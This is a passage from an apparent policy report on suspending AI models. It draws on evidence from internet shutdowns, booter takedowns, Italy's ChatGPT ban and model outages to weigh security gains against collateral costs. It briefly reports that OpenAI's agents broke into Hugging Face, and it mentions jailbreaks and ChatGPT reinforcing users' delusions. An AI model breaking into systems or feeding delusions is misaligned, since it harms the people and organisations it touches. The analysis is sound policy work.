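Some of the violence during shutdowns comes from the government that ordered them. Uganda blocked social media nationwide on the day of its 2016 presidential election, after the police chief cited a threat to public order. *Pulling through elections by pulling the plug* (Garbe, 2023) examines where violence occurred that day, using 195 of the 238 polling-station checklists that election observers had filled in. Garbe estimated each constituency's opposition support and earlier internet access from a 2019 survey of 2,042 Ugandans. In Garbe's model, the chance of violence against voters at a polling station in an opposition stronghold was 10% if many people had been online before the block and 2% if few had. Police, soldiers and government-backed youth gangs were also more likely to turn up without authorisation in opposition areas where many people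 had been online.

The block covered the whole country, so Garbe had no connected area for comparison. The government may have been more worried about voters in those places anyway, and violence there might have been just as high without the block. Internet access and opposition support together explain only about 2% of the variation in violence. Survey respondents also had to recall, three years later, whether they had been online.

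Garbe's 25 interviews give a clearer idea of what the block did. The opposition party FDC had planned to have ten volunteers at every polling station photograph the results forms and send the pictures to headquarters by WhatsApp. Without WhatsApp, the party needed more than two weeks to collect even some of the forms on paper, but it had only ten days after the results were announced to challenge them. In the less connected district of Kitgum, opposition agents traveled between polling stations in person, and an opposition politician there told Garbe that the agents called for help when they saw something suspicious.

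The link with state violence is stronger in Syria. *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) compared daily records of killings by the government with nationwide internet blackouts during the civil war, from March 2011 to September 2013. According to an account of the research by the digital-rights group EFF, killings rose just before and during the blackouts. The increase was greatest where government troops were fighting armed opponents.

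Gohdes infers that the army cut the network as part of its offensives. Rebels used the internet to coordinate, and some used their phones to aim weapons, Gohdes explains in Good Authority, a politics site. If the army did cut the network for its offensives, the blackouts and the killings both followed from a decision to attack, and as many people might have died with the internet on. *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, from the Hertie School, describes later research by Gohdes, which found that Syrian forces killed more indiscriminately where they restricted access and chose their targets more precisely where they left it open. An open network let them gather information about their opponents.

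Governments may also cut the network to hide what they do. Gohdes tested this for Syria by estimating how many killings had gone unrecorded and found no sign that blackouts concealed more of them. Iran may have been different. *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020) describes how Iran cut off the global internet during protests in November 2019. Amnesty International needed six months to identify details of more than 304 people killed, far more than the documented deaths newspapers reported straight afterwards. Leaked evidence also suggests the government waited until the protests had stopped to reconnect the country.

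This part of the evidence has little bearing on voluntary suspensions, because an AI company that suspends a model has no troops ready to exploit the suspension. It is a reason for more caution when a government orders the suspension.

### What happens when the cut has another cause

When a technical fault takes the internet down, no official has chosen the timing and no police operation accompanies it. Müller and Schwarz (2020), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, used such outages to study attacks on refugees in Germany. They tracked hostility towards refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). When this hostility rose, attacks increased more in towns with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar towns. That alone would not show that Facebook caused any attacks, because people already inclined to violence might also have spent more time on Facebook.

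Internet outages help show whether online posts contribute to violence or only reflect local anger, because they take people off Facebook without changing the town or the mood of the country. If the posts only reflected anger, attacks should have continued during outages. In research covering about 3,300 attacks and 300 major internet disruptions, local outages reduced hate crime, especially where the AfD had many Facebook users, according to a summary by the Migration Data Portal. This is probably the best evidence that losing a connection can prevent violence.

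*Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) compared posts on Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists, with 99 attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten Hindi-speaking Indian states between September 2020 and February 2022. The attacks included assault, harassment and damage to property. "Jai Shri Ram" (glory to Lord Ram) is an ordinary expression of devotion for many Indians, but some attackers have used it as a battle cry. When a larger share of posts contained the phrase, attacks were more frequent the next day. When more posts invoked Kabir, a fifteenth-century saint associated with harmony between Hindus and Muslims, attacks were less frequent. Both links disappeared as more districts in a state lost their internet.

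The outages in this case were government shutdowns, but Schutte and colleagues excluded those officials had justified by communal tension. The remaining shutdowns should therefore have had little to do with whether an attack on a minority was likely that day.

PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Schutte works, says that losing internet access "effectively halted this cycle" of posts and violence. This overstates the finding, because a weaker link between posts and attacks does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. The outages also removed the apparent calming effect of the Kabir posts, so a shutdown could have increased violence on days when peaceful messages were preventing more of it than other posts were causing. There were only 99 attacks in total, so the estimate for days with many outages probably rests on a handful of them.

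A targeted restriction may achieve some of the same gain without taking away anyone's connection. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that Germany's NetzDG, a law that requires large platforms to remove illegal content, reduced anti-refugee crime in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Such a law would not have helped much on Koo, where most posts with the slogan were neither hateful nor false, so a moderator would have had no grounds to remove them. A broad measure has an advantage when nobody can tell the dangerous messages from the harmless ones, but it also removes the messages that help.

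### The people who call the police

Shutting down phone networks can also stop people from warning the authorities. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied the spread of mobile coverage in Iraq between 2004 and 2009, during the insurgency. New coverage reduced insurgent violence by about 40% of its average level in the areas concerned. Roadside bombings also fell, even though phones gave insurgents new ways to set off bombs.

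The drop occurred around towers that brought a signal to places without one, but not around towers that only added capacity where coverage already existed. This makes it less likely that the result is explained by something else about building a tower, such as extra guards or money coming into the area.

Shapiro and Weidmann think that phones helped because residents could report insurgents without being seen talking to a soldier, and because the security forces could track and listen to insurgents' calls. Direct evidence for either explanation is secret, so both remain inferences. The Taliban in Afghanistan apparently feared the tip-offs, since they ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night to stop villagers from calling the military. Insurgents in Iraq, by contrast, threatened companies that were slow to build towers. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*,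 suggest that such differences arise because phones make it easier both for insurgents to organise attacks and for other people to work against them.

Phone coverage can also increase violence overall. Shapiro and Weidmann discuss an earlier study of Africa, in which new coverage raised the chance of armed conflict in an area by between 0.5 and 1 percentage points in the following year. They suggest this happened because many African governments lacked the means to act on tip-offs. The increase may be overstated, because violence is more likely to be reported where people have phones.

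The 40% figure shows that a shutdown can remove protection along with the threat. It can't be used to estimate how much violence a shutdown in Iraq would have caused, because losing coverage for a day is not the reverse of gaining it permanently. In the formula, lost tip-offs reduce f, the share of harm that the measure stops. If those tip-offs would have prevented more attacks than the shutdown does, f is negative. An AI provider that suspends a model loses similar warnings, such as the status report that alerted OpenAI to the campaign against Takaichi.

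### Why shutdowns can look worse than they are

Officials cut networks where they expect trouble, so places with shutdowns would be more violent than places without them even if the shutdowns did nothing. This selection problem can make a helpful measure look harmful.

Suppose riots break out on 40% of days in tense districts and on 5% of days in calm ones. The government shuts down the network in every tense district and nowhere else, which lowers the risk there to 30% and so prevents one riot in four. A researcher who compares the two groups will see riots on 30% of days with a shutdown and 5% without, and may wrongly conclude that shutdowns make riots six times as likely.

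Comparing a district with itself over time controls only for lasting differences between districts. The same district can be calm on Monday and close to a riot on Thursday, when officials act. Mustafa plays down this problem in a worldwide report, citing earlier research that found political violence did not influence governments' decisions to limit access, but that research covered non-democracies. Miner found that shutdowns in India mostly follow violence by opposition groups and come before military violence escalates, in areas where the ruling party has less support. Indian states order shutdowns locally, in some cases for a single district or town, as Miner explains in a summary for IGCC, so officials can choose places where trouble is likely.

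This especially weakens Rydzak's finding on India. If officials cut the network when they fear a riot and leave it on for an ordinary march, violence will exceed peaceful protest during shutdowns even if nobody changes tactics. Rydzak may still be right, but the same figures would appear if the shutdowns had no effect.

Other biases make shutdowns look more effective than they are. Police reinforcements often arrive at the same time, and a government that acts at the height of a crisis will see some improvement afterwards because crises subside on their own. The table shows what determined the timing of shutdowns in the main studies of violence and protest.

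| Study | What determined the timing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hassanpour, Egypt | A government facing an uprising | Protest spread across Cairo |
| Rydzak, India | State governments, often during unrest | Violent protest rose more than peaceful protest |
| Gohdes, Syria | Probably the army's own offensives | Killings by the state rose |
| Mustafa, Pakistan | A government expecting attacks | Attacks fell, then rose the next day |
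| Mustafa, 146 countries | Governments, for any reason | No clear change in casualties |
| Schutte and colleagues, India | Officials, for reasons other than communal tension | The link between posts and attacks disappeared |
| Müller and Schwarz, Germany | Technical faults | Attacks on refugees fell |
| Shapiro and Weidmann, Iraq | The building of new phone towers | Violence fell once people had phones |

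Three of the four studies of shutdowns that officials timed in response to violence or unrest report more violence or wider protest. Where the timing had little to do with the threat, results from Germany and, more tentatively, India suggest that losing a connection can weaken one cause of violence. These results make it hard to argue that shutdowns generally backfire.

This doesn't show that ordering a shutdown works, because a fault at Facebook gives nobody a reason to be angry with the government, and no army plans an offensive around it. Both studies also concern attacks on minorities, which online hostility can plausibly set off within days. We can infer little from them about an organised group that can wait, as Pakistan's attackers seem to have done. The Iraqi result, which also has a fairly strong design, suggests a harm that neither study measured.

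The security gains in this research are weak and inconsistent. A shutdown seems most likely to help when the violence depends on the network at that moment and the urge to commit it will soon pass. None of these studies shows a deliberate shutdown reducing violence for long. They do not rule out that some shutdowns help, because one that prevented a massacre in a single town would barely change a worldwide average, and a researcher might well record the day as uneventful.

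## Where users go when a service is closed

When an authority closes a single website, app or AI model, its users usually have alternatives, whereas a network shutdown takes away most ways of communicating at once. How many users switch, and how soon, depends on how good the alternatives are, how quickly people can find them, how much money, effort or risk switching involves, and how badly people want what they have lost.

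Some users will try to bypass the block, while others will move to another supplier. Bypassing works only if the service is still running somewhere, so it can't restore access to a model that the provider has removed from its servers for everyone. When OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023, ChatGPT kept working in the rest of Europe, and some Italians apparently regained access. Evidence about bypassing therefore matters mainly for regional blocks and for suspensions that exempt approved customers, whose accounts an attacker might steal.

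### Getting round a block

In late September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, China's government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. People there could get round such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, but few had done so. By a rough estimate, 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a typical day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked. On the day Instagram was blocked, an app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes a forum where users were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

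After Instagram was blocked in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376, in a sample of posts tagged with a location there. That is a large effect for a block that anyone could get round with a little effort, though people who tag their location may not be typical, so the share among all users could be different. Those who stayed had been getting more likes and comments than those who left, so they had more to lose by leaving.

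As a side effect of the block, people who got a VPN for Instagram could also reach everything else the government had blocked. Sign-ups to Twitter from the mainland jumped by more than 600% that day, and most of the accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers and athletes. But readers also opened blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about 160,000 more times than in the week before, including pages on the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

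Something similar could happen with AI. A person who loses a hosted model may learn to run an open-weight one, which they can then use for any purpose without a company monitoring it. The effect in China was probably so strong because the block was sudden, Instagram was hard to replace and the authorities did not punish people for using VPNs. China's government had slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014, which may have let people leave gradually without learning to bypass the block, but an emergency suspension has to be sudden.

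Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, after ordering platforms to register. Within five days, Proton VPN was reporting sign-ups from Nepal 8,000% above the baseline, or 81 times the usual number, according to Tom's Guide's *Proton VPN sign-ups in Nepal rocket to 8,000% over the baseline*. Without knowing how many people usually signed up, we can't tell what share of Nepalis got round the block. Proton VPN, which has an obvious interest in such figures, reported a larger increase of 12,000% in Togo the same year.

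The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, reports that many Nepalis didn't need a VPN because TikTok and Viber had registered and stayed open. According to TechNadu's *Nepal Sees 8,000% Surge in VPN Sign-Ups After Social Media Ban*, TikTok became the main place to organise rallies against the ban. Crowds filled the streets of Kathmandu on 8 September, 21 protesters were dead by the next day, and the government suspended the ban.

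*Connectivity Without Access* (Mishra and Jawed, 2025) describes the ban as the trigger for the protests, although the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi points out that anger over corruption also drove them. Nepal is somewhat better evidence of backlash than most of the shutdowns in the previous section. In those cases, officials often cut the network because they already expected trouble, whereas Nepal's stated reason was a dispute over registration, and the mass protests came after the block. Still, Nepal is only one country, and its people already had grievances before the block. For an AI company, the more useful lesson is probably that closing 26 platforms did not stop people from organising while one popular platform, TikTok, stayed open.

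### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, four months after its launch, citing privacy concerns. The ban gave economists an early chance to measure what people do when they lose access to a hosted AI model. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. They mainly measured whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that other people can install.

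Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant difference from the Austrians and French. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale of 0 to 100, then declined. Use of the harder-to-block routes into Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost a couple of days finding a way round the ban and then carried on as before.

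That may be right, but the evidence is thin. A typical programmer in the study published a release on only about 2% of days. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of output on two groups of programmers, and only one of the eight results for the first two days was statistically significant. If the tests were independent and the ban had no effect, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. The significant result was, however, on the measure they preferred. It is also unclear whether the people searching for VPNs were the programmers whose output recovered.

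Some programmers may have switched tools instead of bypassing the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, reports that searches for VPNs returned to normal once the ban ended. It adds that bypassing makes the measured effect too small, because the comparison counts people who still had ChatGPT as people who had lost it. This matters for estimating what ChatGPT is worth to a programmer, but much less for judging the ban, because bypassing is one of the ban's effects.

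If the recovery was real, programmers lost little from the ban because they had good alternatives, and a criminal would have lost just as little. Better substitutes reduce both the burden a suspension puts on innocent users and the harm it prevents.

### What happened when police closed attack sites

Among services that the authorities have closed repeatedly, booters are probably the most similar to a hosted AI model with rivals. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month. As with a hosted model, customers rent an ability that runs on someone else's machines, and they don't need to understand how it works. Researchers can also count attacks worldwide, whichever site sold them, by running decoy computers that attackers try to use. This lets them see much of the harm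 that moves to other sites after a closure, which an AI provider usually can't.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used such counts to estimate how many attacks would have happened anyway, given the trend and the time of year. The table combines their results with those of *Assessing the Aftermath*, which covers later police action.

| Date | What closed | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
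|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The section of HackForums where booters advertised | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Webstresser, one large booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | Seven working booters | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | 48 booters, half of those operating | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | 11 booters, nine of them for the second time | No clear fall | – |

In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three biggest booters. As the market recovered, the third booter's share grew to about 60%. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a closed booter that was back among the million most popular websites three days later. Its new address had sat unused since June, and customers could log in with their old accounts.

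The larger operation of December 2022 had a similar result. Police closed 48 booters, but 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. Their new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks fell only temporarily and recovered within about six weeks. The fall may have been partly seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas. When police closed 11 booters the following May, all of them returned and the number of attacks hardly changed. *Assessing the Aftermath* suggests that the December closures had left a smaller and more committed set of customers. Attacks may also have recovered because new booters opened or attackers changed their methods.

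The effect of a closure seems to have depended a good deal on how easily customers could find a new seller. HackforUMS sold no attacks itself, but closing its booter section suppressed attacks for longer than any closure of the booters did. After the 2022 closures, only a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a closed booter went on to try another closed one. Most of the visitors were unsophisticated. Although they were shopping for something illegal, only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or VPN, and none came through Tor.

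Small inconveniences also put many of them off. When PayPal stopped handling payments for vDOS, one of the largest booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. That figure covers only vDOS's customers, so some of the other 89% may have gone to another booter. vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested the men who ran it.

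Closing a service can also provoke its users. After Dutch police led the closure of Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think these were reprisals.

Misusers of a suspended AI model would probably recover in less than six to ten weeks if a rival model allows the same use. Booter customers had to look for an illegal service while search engines hid the results and British police ran fake booters to catch them, whereas AI companies advertise. The police operations also came with arrests and warnings, which frightened some people away, but a suspension carries no threat of prison. On the other hand, every booter will attack whomever the customer names, while another company's model may refuse the request, and a jailbreak that worked on the suspended model may not work on it. If no other model would do what the misusers want,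 the effect could last much longer than ten weeks.

### How good the substitutes for an AI model are

When a company suspends its best model, a competitor will often still be selling one of similar ability. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were roughly tied for the lead on hacking tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). But the competitor can at least restrict or suspend its model too, which nobody can do with an open-weight model.

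Open-weight models are several months behind the best hosted models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a hosted model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

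In the latest measurement, from 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind hosted models on hacking (*Open-weight models*). Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't mean that the gap had grown since July. Epoch AI found that, across abilities in general, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months between January and late May.

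A lag in months measures how long ago hosted models passed the level that open-weight models have now reached, not how far ahead the best hosted model is today. On 17 June 2026, while Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 was in force, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a widely used index. Yet GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index and Fable 5 scored 60. After a hosted model makes a big jump, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still much weaker. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest American hosted models. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single figure because it hides which abilities are being compared.

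The effect of a suspension depends on whether a model that nobody can recall is already good enough for the particular attack. Suppose that an attack first became feasible with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and that GLM-5.2 could do it equally well from June. If every company with a comparable hosted model had suspended it in March, attackers would have been without a good substitute for about three months. By July, they could have switched to GLM-5.2 immediately. The lag is therefore a rough upper limit on how long suspending the newest models can keep a new ability from attackers, and some of that time has usually passed before anyone notices the danger.

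Some attacks can already be carried out without a hosted model, so suspending every hosted model would not prevent them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

Open-weight models are also inexpensive to run. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. Avoiding cloud companies altogether is harder for an attacker, because the best open-weight models need more computing power than most people have at home. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

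Defenders can use the same substitutes. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A hospital or bank that had prepared such a fallback would lose less in a suspension.

There is much less evidence on what individual misusers do after a company cuts off their access. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and a group that OpenAI had removed also used Anthropic's models. People also find ways to use AI services in places where they are banned or unavailable, so a regional block doesn't stop everyone it covers.

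These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often, because companies don't hear from the people who gave up. The booter evidence gives good reason to doubt that nearly everyone carries on elsewhere, although a count of the known cases would suggest it.

### If only the casual misusers stop

When China blocked Instagram and when police closed the booters, casual users left and committed ones stayed. A suspension that removes most misusers may therefore leave most of the danger in place, because the few who remain may be doing most of the damage.

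Suppose that 100 people misuse a model and cause 100 units of harm a week. Ninety of them are casual and cause 30 units between them, while the other ten cause 70. A suspension makes all ninety give up, and the ten find a substitute that is just as good. The number of misusers has fallen by 90% and the harm by only 30%. If the suspension also costs innocent users 50 units a week, as in the earlier examples, the net effect is −20. To break even, the casual users would have to cause at least half the harm. (In the formula, m already counts harm and not people, so it is 0.7 here.)

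How much of the harm comes from casual users depends on the kind of harm. Many booter customers are teenagers who knock opponents out of online games or disrupt exams at their schools, and these attacks are so common that stopping the less determined customers is useful. *Assessing the Aftermath* argues that turning such attacks from a mass market into a problem of skilled individuals would be a significant "win". Closing a service may also reduce AI-written scams or fake sexual images, if many of the people making them would not go to much trouble to find another. Deterring casual users does not help against a well-organised group planning one large attack, which would do the same harm however many of them gave up.

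There may be cheaper ways to deter casual users. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown to people in the UK who searched for booters, warning that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and closed no booters, though its effect faded soon after the adverts ended. A suspension is hard to justify if it would stop only people whom a warning would also stop, because it takes the model away from everyone else too.

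The model was apparently only a convenience for the hackers that OpenAI banned in 2025, but someone equally determined with little training might depend on it completely. Such a person may be unable to run an open-weight model, or may need more help than a weaker model can give. Suspending the stronger model could then stop even a determined attacker like this, at least until an equally capable substitute becomes easy to use.

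## What a suspension costs people who pose no threat

When a provider suspends a model to stop a few people from misusing it, all its other users lose access too, whether or not the alarm was justified. Their losses are the collateral harm, written as c in the formula for the net effect.

The table sorts the losses by the route through which they reach people.

| What people lose | In a network shutdown | In an AI suspension |
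|---|---|---|
| Work and trade | A shop can't take online orders | A programmer works more slowly or misses a deadline |
| Safety services | A hospital can't reach its doctors | A clinic's software stops answering |
| Information | Families can't find out which streets are dangerous | A patient loses a way to make sense of test results |
| Protection against the threat itself | Residents can't warn the police | Programmers lose the tool that finds flaws in their software |
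| Trust | Investors doubt that the connection will last | Businesses avoid building on the model |

Network shutdowns usually cause more of this harm than AI suspensions because they also cut off most of the substitutes. Most of the evidence on the worst losses comes from network shutdowns.

### Twenty days without the internet in Iran

Access Now recorded at least 313 network shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Seventy-five were still in force when 2026 began. The count is a poor guide to the damage. Kenya's block on Telegram during school exams counts as one shutdown, and so would a national blackout. Iraq's 52 internet cuts during exam periods, 36 of them nationwide, count as six shutdowns.

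Iran's government cut the country off from the internet on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* reports that traffic fell by nearly 90% within half an hour that evening, and that less than two hours later it had fallen to almost nothing. The shutdown lasted 20 or 21 days, depending on who counted. A second one began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

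Factnameh, a fact-checking project, put the cost at about $40 million a day. Its method, which appears in ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), is a single multiplication:

4% (digital economy's share of GDP) × $1,016 million (GDP per day) = $40.64 million per day

The estimated loss over 20 days is about $813 million. The method assumes that the digital economy produces nothing during a shutdown, which makes the estimate too high, especially if customers only delay their orders. It also assumes that the other 96% of the economy carries on as usual, which makes the estimate too low, because a carpet seller who finds buyers on Instagram may not count as part of the digital economy. GDP also leaves out harm that nobody pays for, such as a week of not knowing whether a relative is alive.

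Other estimates differ widely. Iran's deputy minister for information technology admitted to losses of up to $4.3 million a day, while the monitoring group NetBlocks estimated more than $37 million, according to The National's *View from Tehran* (2026). An Iranian industry body counted over $20 million a day in direct losses alone (Şanlı, *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*, 2026). IntelliNews' *Iran's internet shutdown inflicts $60mn daily economic losses* (2026) gives $50–60 million. Official figures also vary widely. An economist told the German broadcaster DW that they put the loss at $37.7 million, nearly nine times the deputy minister's upper figure.

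An older rule of thumb gives a far larger number. The Internet Society's *Policy Brief* (2019) quotes a 2016 study by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that a shutdown in a highly connected country costs $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. Iran has about 90 million people, some 73 million of them online, so it counts as highly connected. The rule would put its losses at about $212 million a day, or a fifth of Iran's daily output. Deloitte probably based its average mostly on much richer countries.

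Tens of millions of dollars a day seems a reasonable guess for the cost of the shutdown, but it is hard to be more exact or to separate the shutdown's effects from those of the violence around it. Security forces killed thousands of protesters and bystanders within two days in January, and shops would have lost trade that month even with a perfect connection.

### When a hospital can't call its doctors

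The effects on health care are better documented in testimony than in numbers. In *The knock-on effects of COVID-19 pandemic on the supply and availability of generic medicines in Ethiopia*, a hospital pharmacist in western Ethiopia describes losing phone and internet service for more than three months, partly during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pharmacist could not ask the supply agency for more medicines, the hospital's stock-tracking software stopped working, and travelling to the agency was dangerous. Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns Impact Human Rights, Economy, And Day To Day Life* quotes a UN human rights officer on hospitals that put up loudspeakers because they had no other way to call their doctors in an emergency.

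In January 2025, the authorities shut down the internet in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as rebels advanced on the city. Rosson and Anthonio report that a UN official said the shutdown "severely hindered" the humanitarian response. That month, soldiers in Myanmar cut phone and internet service in the township of Tamu while the air force was bombing nearby towns. Residents could no longer get news of the strikes. An aid worker said people had learned to take shelter as soon as the signal dropped.

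Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes similar losses during the second Iranian shutdown, when people had trouble finding out where strikes were happening and how to reach medical care safely. A shutdown also makes it harder to take part in politics. In an experiment reported in Shandler's *Measuring the Political and Social Implications of Government-Initiated Cyber Shutdowns* (2018), people without internet access were significantly less able to complete tasks needed for political participation.

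These accounts show how a shutdown can injure or kill people, but not how many it has killed. It is also hard to separate a shutdown's effects from those of the war or epidemic under way at the time. A blackout in Portugal in April 2025 shows the effects of losing communications more clearly, because it happened in peacetime. It took down mobile networks, landlines and the internet. *When the lights went out* reports that people temporarily could not reach the emergency number, 112, and that hospitals could not coordinate with one another or with the ambulance service. Many hospitals went back to using paper. Portugal's health minister said that staff later dealt with every unanswered call, but a delayed response may come too late for someone having a heart attack.

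People can call an ambulance without an AI model, so suspending one endangers patients only where a service depends on it and has no other way to do the same job.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Researchers can use technical outages of AI services much as they used internet faults in Germany. Three researchers at Singapore Management University studied eight ChatGPT outages that occurred during US stock-market hours between February and August 2023 and lasted about two hours on average. Trading in shares fell roughly 10% below its normal level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*.

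The drop in trading did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just published news, and larger among institutions than among private investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that private investors traded 5.6% less during outages.

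These figures measure reliance better than harm. An investor who trades two hours late, or doesn't trade at all, may have lost nothing. The eight outages happened when ChatGPT had few serious rivals. Investors could now switch to another model, but they may also use AI for far more of their work.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 seems to have been more expensive. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI fell by about 9% relative to those of less exposed companies, and that smaller firms did worse. The fall probably reflects fears about the future more than work lost in April, because a few weeks without a chatbot can hardly have cut a company's value by 9%. Investors didn't know when the ban would end or what Italy might restrict next. If those fears caused most of the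 fall, a credible end date would have removed much of the cost.

The same ban may have hurt beginners most. *Beyond Code* reports that productivity fell by 15.2% among programmers new to GitHub, while more experienced users saw no significant change. It adds that the newcomers had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. That claim is weakly supported, because by then their productivity no longer differed significantly from its pre-ban level.

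In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, one of several available models, for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. It measured how often proposed changes to a program were incorporated within a week. This happened 1.4 percentage points more often when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a margin of error from 1.4 points less often to 4.3 points more often. The programmers proposed about five changes a day before, during and after the suspension.

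Almost all of them had switched to another model, three quarters of the time to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The weaker model was apparently good enough for everyday programming.

The study could have missed some losses. More than 90% of changes were accepted before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample of accepted changes that Hua checked, 95% had been approved by the person who wrote them. A programmer might have spent twice as long on a change, or written a worse one, without affecting the result. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had built a working routine around it. Suspending a model that people had used for a year might do much more harm.

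Losing every model at once is harder. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to give up AI models for four working days and keep a diary. They put off some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their writing. An English teacher worked overtime. One student said she would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Some participants also understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

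We can't infer what a typical worker would lose from ten volunteers, six of them students. The volunteers also knew that the models would be back on the fifth day, so postponing a task was sensible, but it might not be in a suspension with no end date.

### The return of GPT-4o

A suspension can deprive some people of emotional support as well as a tool. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o. Some users complained about broken working routines, and others were grieving. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back, and called suddenly removing models that people depended on "a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5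 backlash*.

Upvotes don't show how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were distressed, or for how long. Still, these users had lost only one model and got a newer one in its place. Even a more capable model may not be a substitute for someone attached to the old model's manner, whereas a programmer can switch to another model that writes equally good code.

An emergency suspension might be easier to accept, because the provider can explain the danger and intends to restore the model. But it could be worse for someone who turns to the model in a crisis and finds it unavailable. The provider can at least tell users what has happened and direct them to human help.

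People can be attached to a model that isn't good for them. Platformer also describes ChatGPT conversations that reinforced people's delusions, and a pause might help some of those users. Nobody should count on this benefit when deciding on a suspension for other reasons, because the users a pause would help are hard to tell apart from those it would hurt.

### Depending on one provider

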